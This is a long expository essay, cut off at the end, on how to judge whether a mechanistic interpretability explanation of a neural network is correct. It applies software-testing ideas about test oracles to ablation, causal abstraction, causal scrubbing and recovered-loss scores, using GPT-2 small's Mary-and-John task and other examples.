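# The test-oracle problem in interpretability: deciding whether a mechanistic explanation has passed

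## Background: circuits, ablations and test oracles

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the inside of a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. They propose mechanistic explanations, which are claims about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour and what each part computes. They then need a way to decide whether an explanation is right. Software engineers call a procedure that checks whether a result is correct a "test oracle", and they call the difficulty of getting one "the test-oracle problem". The problem is unusually hard for neural networks because nobody designed the mechanism. Training determined the numbers inside the network, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those numbers do.

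### Networks, activations and loss

A neural network is a long calculation that researchers divide into components. Each component takes in numbers, computes with them and passes the results to later components. The numbers a component outputs on a given input are its activation. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the main components are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single position. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 in all.

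The model's output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Loss measures how badly the model did, and is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. If that probability is 0.49, the loss is −ln 0.49, or about 0.71. At a probability of 0.98 the loss is about 0.02, and at 0.01 it is about 4.61. Researchers usually average the loss over many texts and call the average the model's loss.

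### Mary and John

Much of the argument about how to test explanations has focused on one task, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* because it is meaningful as language but has a simple solution, which is to give the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name an average probability of 49% and ranked it above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

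Their main measure was the logit difference, here Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the raw score the model computes for a token before converting all the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56. Because probabilities grow exponentially with logits, a difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, and reports an accuracy of only about 80% for GPT-2 small. The most likely reason for the gap is a difference in scoring, since it is easier for the model to rank "Mary" above "John" than above every other token in the vocabulary. So even the claim that the model gets the sentence right depends on the choice of criterion.

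### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John task consists of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that a name, here John, has already occurred. Others, the "S-inhibition heads", use that signal to steer the last stage of the computation away from the repeated name. The "name-mover heads" then copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

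Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe it as the most studied circuit in the language-model literature. The evidence for it, as for most circuits, comes largely from ablation. To ablate a component is to replace its activation with another value, run the rest of the model and see what changes. Researchers can ablate one component to learn whether the behaviour depends on it, or ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, which is how Wang and colleagues define running the circuit on its own. They can also ablate a single connection, which changes the input to just one later component instead of every later component that receives the activation.

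The replacement value matters a good deal. Suppose a model has only two components, P and Q, and its logit difference between Mary and John is simply P + Q. On the Mary and John sentence P outputs 5 and Q outputs 1, for a total of 6. On three reference sentences P outputs 2, 3 and 4, an average of 3. There are three common ways to ablate P:

| Treatment of P | Value used for P | Logit difference | Fall |
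|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Mean ablation (average over the reference sentences) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Resampling ablation (value from the reference sentence where P outputs 2) | 2 | 3 | 3 |

P is the same component in every row, but its apparent importance is 5, 2 or 3. The resampling result also depends on the draw. With the reference sentence on which P outputs 4, the fall is only 1. The average fall over all three draws is 2, the same as for mean ablation, because this toy model only adds. A real network also applies nonlinear functions, so the average effect of many replacements generally differs from the effect of the average replacement.

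*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting an activation into its average over the reference inputs and its deviation from that average. P's activation of 5, for example, becomes 3 + 2. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, which varies with the input.

Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation for this reason. They argued that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on the usual 3 as a constant. Zero ablation also gave noisy results in their experiments. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, makes the same criticism. But an average can also be a value that the model never produces. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle. If a component only ever outputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), their average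 is (0, 0), which the component never outputs and which zero ablation would also have supplied. Resampling at least uses activations that the component had on some input, although it may combine them with activations from elsewhere in the model that would never normally occur with them.

*Thinking Sparks!* nonetheless used zero ablation, because the versions of mean ablation it tried often barely separated one group of heads from another. It took a large effect as evidence only that the model needs those heads when nothing replaces them, which is a modest and probably fair reading. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds a replacement value found by optimisation to the usual three options, and notes that researchers often leave such choices implicit.

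The choice of reference sentences also matters, because mean ablation keeps whatever stays constant across them. Every sentence of the Mary and John type repeats a name, so an average over such sentences would preserve the information that a name has been repeated, which is part of what the circuit supposedly works out. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", which has the same grammar but no repeated name and no single right answer.

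### Test oracles

The problem of judging results is older in software testing. A test needs inputs and a way to judge the outputs, called the test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. In a 1981 text, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, such as a table, hand-calculated values or simulation results. Barr and colleagues observe that researchers have spent decades automating test input generation but put much less effort into automating the verdict, which is now the bottleneck.

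Some programs have no such mechanism. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called them "non-testable programs" and described them as "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". One example is a program that computes an unknown constant to a million digits, which nobody would have written if the digits were already known. Weyuker also observed that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a program that gives the cosine of some angle as 4.2 has a fault, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Such a check is a partial oracle, which can decide only some cases or check only some properties.

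An explanation of why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" is hard to check for much the same reason as the output of a non-testable program. Researchers are trying to discover the mechanism, so they have no known correct answer to compare the explanation with.

Barr and colleagues define test oracles formally. For a program that should square its input, one run is a pair of an input and an output, such as (3, 9). A test oracle D is a partial function from runs to true or false, "partial" because it may return no verdict on some runs. (Their full definition covers whole sequences of inputs and observations, including things like running time.) An ideal oracle G, the ground truth, gives the right verdict on every run. Nobody can know G except in trivial cases such as squaring.

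An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. For every run a:

- Soundness: D(a) ⇒ G(a)
- Completeness: G(a) ⇒ D(a)

An oracle for squaring that accepts any non-negative output is complete, because the square of a real number is never negative, but it is not sound, because it also accepts the incorrect pair (3, 10). An oracle that accepts only (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) and rejects everything else is sound but not complete, because it rejects the correct pair (4, 16). If it instead returned no verdict on pairs outside that list, it would neither accept nor reject (4, 16). Neither property is worth much alone, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

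Barr and colleagues also allow for a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. Tests of mechanistic explanations often return a number too, though usually not a probability, and somebody then has to choose the pass mark.

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) write in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* that most software oracles aim at completeness and few are sound. An oracle typically inspects only some of a program's outputs and internal state, so it misses faults that show up elsewhere. Completeness can fail too, as when an oracle expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects a program that returns 1.3334, although the application needs no greater accuracy. If an oracle is close to complete but far from sound, its rejections are more informative than its acceptances.

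Staats and colleagues define both properties relative to particular tests, so even a perfect oracle can accept a run of a faulty program. For example, a program that should square its input but doubles it instead will still return the right answer, 4, when given 2. In *Oracles Are About Problems, Not Correctness* (2015), on the blog DevelopSense, the software tester Michael Bolton objects to Howden's emphasis on correctness and argues that an oracle can help people recognise a problem but can never prove a program right. This seems correct for tests on a sample of inputs, but a mathematical proof that covers every input is a different kind of evidence.

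### Which way "sound" and "complete" run

The terms "soundness" and "completeness" cause confusion because their meanings can swap depending on what an analysis is supposed to establish. Smaragdakis, in lecture slides on program analysis, defines soundness as "analysis claim implies truth". A sound tool that claims to find a certain kind of bug therefore raises no false alarms, while a sound type checker, which claims that a program is free of type errors, misses no such errors. Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, makes the same point with a bank that blocks a genuine card payment. The bank's check is incomplete as a device for stopping fraud, since it raised a false alarm, but unsound to a customer who regards the card as a means of payment.

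An oracle for mechanistic explanations is sound if no false explanation passes it and complete if no true explanation fails it. These definitions agree with those of Barr and colleagues and with *OASIs Oracle Assessment and Improvement Tool*, which equates soundness with no missed faults and completeness with no false alarms. Circuit research uses "completeness" for an unrelated property of circuits. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete when it contains all the components that the model uses for the task.

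### Where oracles come from

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by the source of the verdict. The largest group, 317 publications, covers specified oracles, which check a program against a formal statement of what it should do. For the squaring program, the statement would be that the output equals the input times itself. Another 245 cover derived oracles, which use other evidence, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program, a second version written independently (a pseudo-oracle), or a relation that must hold between runs (a metamorphic relation), such as −3 and 3 having the same square. Implicit oracles, the subject of 76 publications, use the general knowledge that certain events, such as crashes, are nearly always faults. The remaining 56 deal with situations where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge. They mostly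 propose ways to reduce the number of cases the person must inspect or to make those cases easier to understand.

Not all of these oracles carry over to explanations of neural networks. An implicit oracle helps little, because a false account of the name-mover heads does not cause a crash. The rules of the task provide a specified oracle for the model's output, since they fix "Mary" as the right answer, but they do not specify how GPT-2 small should arrive at it. A specified oracle for the mechanism exists only when researchers have built a network around a mechanism they chose. For a model trained in the ordinary way, that leaves derived oracles and human judgement.

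## What it would mean for an explanation to be correct

In software testing the program is on trial. In interpretability the explanation is on trial, and the network is what testers compare it with. If GPT-2 small wrongly answers "John", a correct explanation should predict "John" as well. The vocabulary of testing carries over roughly as follows:

| Software testing | Mechanistic interpretability |
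|---|---|
| Program under test | The explanation |
| Test input | An input to the network, often with some activations changed |
| Expected result | What the network does with that input and those changes |
| Fault | A wrong claim about which component matters or what it computes |
| Specification | The network's actual mechanism, which nobody has written down |

Researchers have a perfect oracle for a network's outputs, because they can run the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers also know every weight, can intervene anywhere with arbitrary precision and can repeat any experiment exactly. But researchers have no oracle for a description such as "copies the remaining name", because the activations of a name-mover head are only numbers and do not come labelled with what the head does.

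Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer closely match the real ones. Most tests check the first kind, sometimes while changing activations inside the network, and researchers then infer the second. Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, works this way. It swaps activations where the explanation implies that the swap won't change the network's behaviour. This resembles property-based testing in software, in which the tester states a general property and a tool generates many cases to look for a violation.

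### Same output, different steps

Two sorting programs show why it is risky to infer from matching outputs that two systems work the same way. Mergesort splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Quicksort picks one number, the pivot, moves smaller numbers in front of it and larger ones behind it, and then does the same to each part. Given [3, 1, 4, 2], mergesort first produces [1, 3] and [2, 4], while quicksort with 3 as the pivot first produces [1, 2] and [4]. Both return [1, 2, 3, 4]. The programs are extensionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output on every input considered, whatever their inner steps.

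Someone who explained a quicksort program as mergesort would pass any test that compared only the sorted lists. Their explanation would correctly predict the program's output but could badly mispredict its running time. On an already sorted list of 1,000 numbers, quicksort with the first number as pivot makes 499,500 comparisons, while mergesort makes fewer than 9,000. The explanation also wouldn't help them repair the program by editing mergesort's sorted halves, because quicksort never creates them.

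An explanation can give the right output on every input considered and still fail on others. Suppose the quicksort program has a fault and discards any other number equal to the pivot. It still agrees with mergesort on lists without repeated numbers, but on [2, 1, 2] it returns [1, 2]. A tester who used only lists without repeats would accept an explanation that is wrong about the steps and, on some lists outside the test set, wrong about the output as well. This matters because people often want a mechanistic explanation in order to predict behaviour on inputs they have not tried.

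In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) object that the two main formal approaches, causal scrubbing and causal abstraction, tend to compare outputs without directly comparing inner states. An appendix to the paper discusses an example from Scheurer and colleagues (2023) in which a component holds 1/x, for some positive input x, but is described in the explanation as holding x. When x is 4, the component outputs 0.25. Causal scrubbing replaces this with the component's output on another input that is equivalent under the explanation, meaning one where x is also 4. The replacement is also 0.25, so nothing changes and the explanation gets a perfect score.

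The explanation seems adequate for a reader who only wants to know where the information is, since the component does carry the value of x in some form. But a researcher who doubles the component's output, expecting to change x from 4 to 8, will raise the output from 0.25 to 0.5, which the rest of the network treats as an x of 2.

### Causal abstraction

We can say that an explanation and a network take the same steps only if we have a way to match "the first pair is equal" with a list of activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) gives the most developed theory of this. Roughly, a simple algorithm is a correct abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

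Their worked example is a network that receives four shapes, in two pairs. It should answer True if both pairs match or if neither does, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

- Y₁ is True if the first two shapes are equal.
- Y₂ is True if the last two shapes are equal.
- The answer is True if Y₁ equals Y₂.

Suppose someone claims that four particular neurons hold Y₂. To test this, researchers first run the network on a base input, such as (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), where Y₁ is True and Y₂ is False, so the answer is False. They then run it on a source input, (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), where Y₂ is True. Finally, they run the base input again, but with the four neurons set to the activations they had on the source input. In the algorithm, changing Y₂ to True changes the answer to True, so the network's answer should also change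 to True if the claim is right.

This swap is an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same answer. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source, few enough to try them all. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it would implement the algorithm, and confirmed that the network's answer matched the algorithm's after every swap.

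The theory also allows an explanation to leave things out. Bubble sort repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers and swaps those in the wrong order. Geiger and colleagues describe it first with every comparison included, then with only the state of the list after each pass, and finally with only the unsorted and sorted lists. All three are correct abstractions of the same program. By the same reasoning, quicksort and mergesort share a description at the coarsest level but have different ones at finer levels. So nobody can judge whether an explanation is correct until its author has said how much detail it is supposed to capture.

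In a trained network, a variable such as Y₂ is usually spread over many neurons that also help represent other things, so researchers learn a translation between activations and the algorithm's variables. In distributed alignment search, the standard method, this translation is a rotation of the activations. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts, so part of the test is trained to make the explanation pass.

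### When any translation is allowed

A rotation is a linear operation, and it can find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions. Geiger and colleagues worry that this assumption is "too restrictive" and would rather leave the choice of units open. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if the choice is completely open: any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs it. The theorem needs five assumptions:

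1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Every layer gives different activations for different inputs, so no information about the input disappears.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result holds because the translation can carry out the algorithm itself. The second assumption lets a sufficiently flexible translation recover the whole input from any layer and compute any variable the algorithm needs. The third lets it then write back activations that lead to the required answer. The network only has to preserve its input and respond to the activations written back.

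The experiments went further than the theorem. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the Mary and John task. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible enough translation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models after full training, although they never learned the task. On the task with two pairs, a small network with random weights reached over 80%.

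The method failed for one of the algorithms for that task, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. Accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, with every kind of translation. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the translation's limited capacity, because the network did seem to encode the first item. A proof that a perfect translation exists does not mean that training will find it. A translation learned with one set of names also failed on sentences with different names. Testing on new names therefore detects a translation that would pass on an ordinary held-out set, which has familiar names in new sentences.

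Linear translations gave more sensible results. For the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, roughly in step with the model's own performance on the task. Sutter and colleagues admit, however, that they cannot formally justify the intuition that researchers should use only linear translations. Even these sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task. There is also growing evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear test would reject a true explanation involving those concepts. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a strict limit on translations can make the oracle incomplete while a permissive one makes it unsound, and there is no agreed principle for deciding how strict to be.

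This means that a high interchange intervention accuracy is hard to interpret unless we know how flexible the translation was and how well the same procedure does on an untrained network. I don't think it refutes explanations that have passed with a linear translation.

### Is there one correct explanation?

Even simple translations let a surprising number of explanations through. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the candidate circuits and try them one by one. The main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including:

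- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The two versions always give the same answer but take different steps. When A and B are both 1, the bracketed expressions both equal 1 in the first version and both equal 0 in the second.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two algorithms and searched for places in the network where interchange interventions would give perfect accuracy. They found 159 such placements, with at least one for each algorithm.

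Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. The median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the count, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

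If only one of the 45,543 interpretations is correct, the tests accepted 45,542 false ones, but more than one could be correct. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and a network with spare capacity might compute the same thing in two places. Different circuits could also be overlapping samples of one larger mechanism.

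*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports evidence for this last possibility in real language models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, producing D after A B C D … A B C. Using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others, an automated method found 75 circuits in five Pythia models. The circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger, but other results suggest that the models do not handle rare tokens by a separate mechanism. Connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between rare and common tokens also did not disrupt the computation.

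A negative result like this is informative only if the tests could have found a difference. To check this, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required a memorised answer. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same procedure then detected the difference. In the Pythia models, the procedure could still have missed small effects of around one or two percentage points of accuracy, as well as differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

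The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. One found that different-looking circuits were interchangeable in use, and the other found that interchangeable circuits supported different explanations of the steps in the computation. "One mechanism" therefore has to mean that swaps and transfers reveal no difference, and swaps cannot distinguish extensionally equivalent explanations, those that give the same output for every input.

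Perhaps a correct explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the model. They cite a dispute about distributed alignment search, in which critics argued that the method's swaps can activate dormant pathways, which play no part in normal operation, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still predicted and controlled behaviour. There is some precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different basic entities but make identical predictions.

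The analogy works only when the rival explanations make identical predictions, and tests on a sample cannot establish that. The faulty quicksort, for example, gave the same output as mergesort on lists without repeated numbers. Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing the simplest candidate does not solve the problem either, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and it would be odd to reject a completely different account for having one extra node.

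Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a middle position. They argue that a network has one ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned, but that the best explanation to give somebody depends on the concepts they already have and what they want to do. Someone who wants to steer a model crudely needs less precision than someone who wants a guarantee about its behaviour. This view accounts well for the different descriptions of bubble sort, but it doesn't help us choose between two explanations that conflict at the same level of detail.

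### Writing the specification down

Some researchers have tried to state in advance what an explanation must satisfy. Palumbo and colleagues borrow from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that replaces a program's exact values with simpler ones. They divide the network t into a sequence of components and the explanation h into the same number of steps. For each step i, an abstraction function αᵢ translates activations into the explanation's terms, such as "this clause contains a and b". A concretisation function γᵢ translates back into activations. Four axioms then compare the two:

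| | Explanation runs from the start | Explanation supplies one step |
|---|---|---|
| Compare inner states | 1. Prefix equivalence | 2. Component equivalence |
| Compare final outputs | 3. Prefix replaceability | 4. Component replaceability |

For example, if t₁…ᵢ and h₁…ᵢ are the first i steps of each, prefix equivalence requires that

Pr[αᵢ(t₁…ᵢ(x)) = h₁…ᵢ(α₀(x))] ≥ 1 − ε

The explanation's account of the inner state after step i must match the translated activations on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The test for replaceability is to use γᵢ to translate the explanation's result into activations, run the rest of the network on them and check that the final output is unchanged.

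The axioms in the left-hand column matter because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is independently wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole chain is free of error on only about 82% of inputs (0.98¹⁰). Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known study of a network trained on modular addition gave evidence similar to what axioms 2 and 4 require, but nothing similar for axioms 1 and 3. They regard their axioms as necessary, though possibly not sufficient, and leave people to judge whether an explanation is understandable.

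The case study in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* is a two-layer transformer trained to decide whether a logical formula with up to five true-or-false variables can be made true. It was right 99.76% of the time. Five variables have only 32 possible combinations of values, and the network seemed to test the formula on them, with 34 neurons in the second layer responding to particular combinations. The paper compares two accounts of those neurons. In the simpler account, each neuron has a list of combinations and becomes active if the formula is true under any of them. The more complicated account uses decision trees, which allow some combinations to lower a neuron's activation.

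| Estimated upper bound on errors | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Inner state does not match | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final output changes | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| Final output changes, without amplification | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The simple account is clearly better at reproducing the answer but worse at describing the neurons, so a test that looked only at outputs would pick the account that is less accurate about the inner steps. The axioms have the advantage of exposing this conflict, but they do not determine which account is correct or how small ε has to be.

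The last row also shows that the good scores in the second row depend partly on how γ was built. When translating back into activations, the researchers set each active neuron to 2, although they counted a neuron as active from 0.5 upwards. Without that amplification, both explanations did far worse.

The result can also depend heavily on α, as the modular addition network shows. Its inner states are continuous, so someone must decide when two of them count as equal. When Palumbo and colleagues treated states as equal if they had identical effects on everything downstream, the published explanation matched perfectly. When they rounded to one decimal place, the second component's error bound was 1, the worst possible. The more lenient first rule compares inner states by their consequences for the output, which the first two axioms were meant to avoid, though the rule is reasonable because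 differences with no effect hardly matter.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi approach the specification from the philosophy of science. To count as a valid mechanistic explanation, in their definition, an account must meet four conditions:

- It concerns the network itself, and not a larger system built around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It gives a continuous chain of causes, without gaps.
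- It makes predictions that could turn out false.

A correct explanation must describe how the network produces its outputs, which excludes some accounts that might score well. For instance, one could sort inputs into clusters and predict the same output for every member of a cluster. The predictions would be testable and might often be right, but the account wouldn't describe the network's mechanism.

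For choosing among valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy on the data at hand, success on new data, simplicity, and the ability to account for several observations together. An explanation should also be hard to vary, so that nobody can easily patch it when it fails. They define this with the score

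hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) measures its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. An extra clause that rescues a failed prediction has to improve the fit by more than it adds in complexity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a hard case. Two research groups analysed the same model, trained on an algebraic task, and published explanations that both appeared valid but contradicted each other. If both explanations meet the four conditions, the conditions cannot decide between them. The virtues might, if one explanation predicted new data better. If both explanations predicted equally well, the choice would depend on simplicity, which has at least three measures: the number of entities an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program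 that would generate it.

Counting an explanation's components and measuring the length of its description can rank explanations differently. Suppose one explanation names three components and gives each a table of 100 entries, while another names six components that all follow a one-line rule. The first has fewer components, but the second has a shorter description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question, so for now the verdict in such a case would depend on which measure the judge preferred.

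## Recovered loss as a pass mark

Researchers often grade an explanation by changing the network's activations in ways that should be harmless if the explanation is correct, then measuring how much the loss rises. They usually convert this rise into a percentage, called the recovered loss. A score of 100% means the network predicted as well as it did before the changes.

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a systematic version of this test. Redwood objected that researchers were inventing new tests for each explanation, and wanted a procedure that would derive the tests mechanically from the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a circuit. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* credits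 causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation.

### Which swaps an explanation permits

The worked example in *Causal Scrubbing* is a small model that takes three numbers and outputs true or false. Three early components, A, B and C, pass their results to a later component, D. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second number is, and D outputs true if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, the third number and component C don't affect the output.

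To test the explanation, its author writes it down in three parts:

- A graph G shows the model's own computation. The author may rearrange it, provided that it still gives the same output on every input in the dataset.
- A graph I shows the proposed algorithm, with one node for each check and one for the "or".
- A correspondence c pairs each node of I with a node of G.

The correspondence pairs A with "first number greater than 3" but does not translate A's activation into true or false. Causal scrubbing therefore has no trained translation that could carry out the algorithm by itself, as one did in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. But it tests the weaker claim that inputs with the same value in the explanation are interchangeable at the matching component.

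The explanation implies that two kinds of swap are harmless. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3, so the model should be able to use A's activation from either one. Since C should not matter, its activation can come from any input. The second and third numbers can also come from any input where they enter A.

The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can at once, working backwards from the output. Suppose the original input is (5, 6, 7):

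1. D should represent "true". The algorithm picks another input for which that holds, say (8, 0, 4), and sets out to rebuild D's activation for it.
2. On (8, 0, 4), A should represent "true" and B "false". For A the algorithm picks an input that also starts with a number above 3, say (9, 2, 1). For B it picks one whose second number is not above 3, say (1, 3, 5). C gets a random input, (2, 7, 7).
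3. Only the first number should matter to A, so A keeps the 9 and takes its other numbers from a random input, (4, 1, 0). It therefore runs on (9, 1, 0). B keeps the 3, takes the rest from (6, 8, 2) and runs on (6, 3, 2).

If the explanation is right, D still outputs "true", because 9 is greater than 3. If A in fact checks the second number, its input is now 1, and the output changes to "false". The algorithm computes the loss of the output against the original input's label and repeats the process with many random draws. The average of these losses is the scrubbed loss.

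### Turning the loss into a score

A scrubbed loss means little without something to compare it with. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* uses the loss after shuffling the labels, so that each of the model's outputs meets the label of a random input. Somebody with no idea how the model works could only propose that its outputs have nothing to do with its inputs, and scrubbing under that proposal gives the shuffled-label loss. The score is then

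recovered loss = 1 − (scrubbed loss − model loss) / (shuffled-label loss − model loss)

The score can exceed 100% or fall below zero. The appendix describes it as "not very meaningful as a fraction" and useful mainly for comparing losses.

Redwood Research first applied the method to a three-layer transformer that judges whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and no bracket closes before its partner opens. The explanation made three claims:

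- Two attention heads check that the counts are equal and that the string starts with an opening bracket, while another head checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero.
- The two counting heads get their information from an earlier head, which computes the proportion of opening brackets.
- The depth-checking head combines separate checks at every position in the string.

The first claim alone recovered 93% of the loss. Adding only the account of the counting heads lowered this to 88%, and adding only the account of the depth-checking head lowered it to 84%. All three claims together recovered 72%.

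More specific explanations permit more swaps, so they have more opportunities to fail. The full explanation combines activations from up to 51 inputs to produce a single answer. An explanation that treats the whole model as one step, "detects balanced strings", scores 100% because it only permits swapping outputs between strings with the same label, which leaves the average loss unchanged. Percentages are therefore useful for comparing explanations only if the explanations are about equally detailed.

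The second application was to induction heads, which help a language model continue repeated text. Suppose "Dursley" has already appeared in a text, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model reaches "urs" again. An induction head attends to the token that followed "urs" last time and copies it, so the model predicts "ley". On the standard account, an earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and the induction head attends to the token marked "urs".

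*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a two-layer model. For the baseline, the researchers took the induction heads' outputs from an unrelated text instead of shuffling labels. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and an explanation's score was the share of that 0.053 increase it recovered. They scrubbed the inputs to the heads' values (the information copied), queries (what a head looks for) and keys (what the queries are matched against), first separately and then together.

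| Explanation | Copied content | Search term | Marks | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| Adds the average behaviour of all the earlier heads | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Lets the head compare the last three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| Leaves four earlier heads unscrubbed | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Describes three of those heads as looking only at the current token | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
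| Adds a rule for unusual tokens, such as quotation marks | 97% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

The researchers were not satisfied with 91%, because they had reached it by leaving some heads out of the test, so they moved to a more specific explanation that scored 86%. This seems the right choice, but readers need to know what each explanation left untested to compare the two scores.

The 35% score was informative because the baseline loss, 0.213, was close to the intact model's. The score corresponds to a loss of about 0.194, only 0.034 above the intact model's. If the baseline loss had been 5, the same explanation would have scored 99.3%, and there might have been no reason to revise it.

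### A constant guess scores 87%

The bracket model had the opposite problem, a baseline that was very easy to beat. About 26% of the strings in its test set were balanced. Someone who knew only this could give every string a 26% probability of being balanced, for an average loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573

This is less than half the scrubbed loss under the full explanation:

| Predictor | Loss | Recovered loss |
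|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Constant guess of 26% | 0.573 | 87% |
| Model scrubbed under all three claims | 1.22 | 72% |
| Intact model with shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% |

The constant guess uses no knowledge of brackets, but the formula scores it higher than an explanation that took considerable research. The 84% explanation also did worse than the constant guess, since its score implies a loss of about 0.69. If the constant guess were the baseline, the full explanation would score about −113%.

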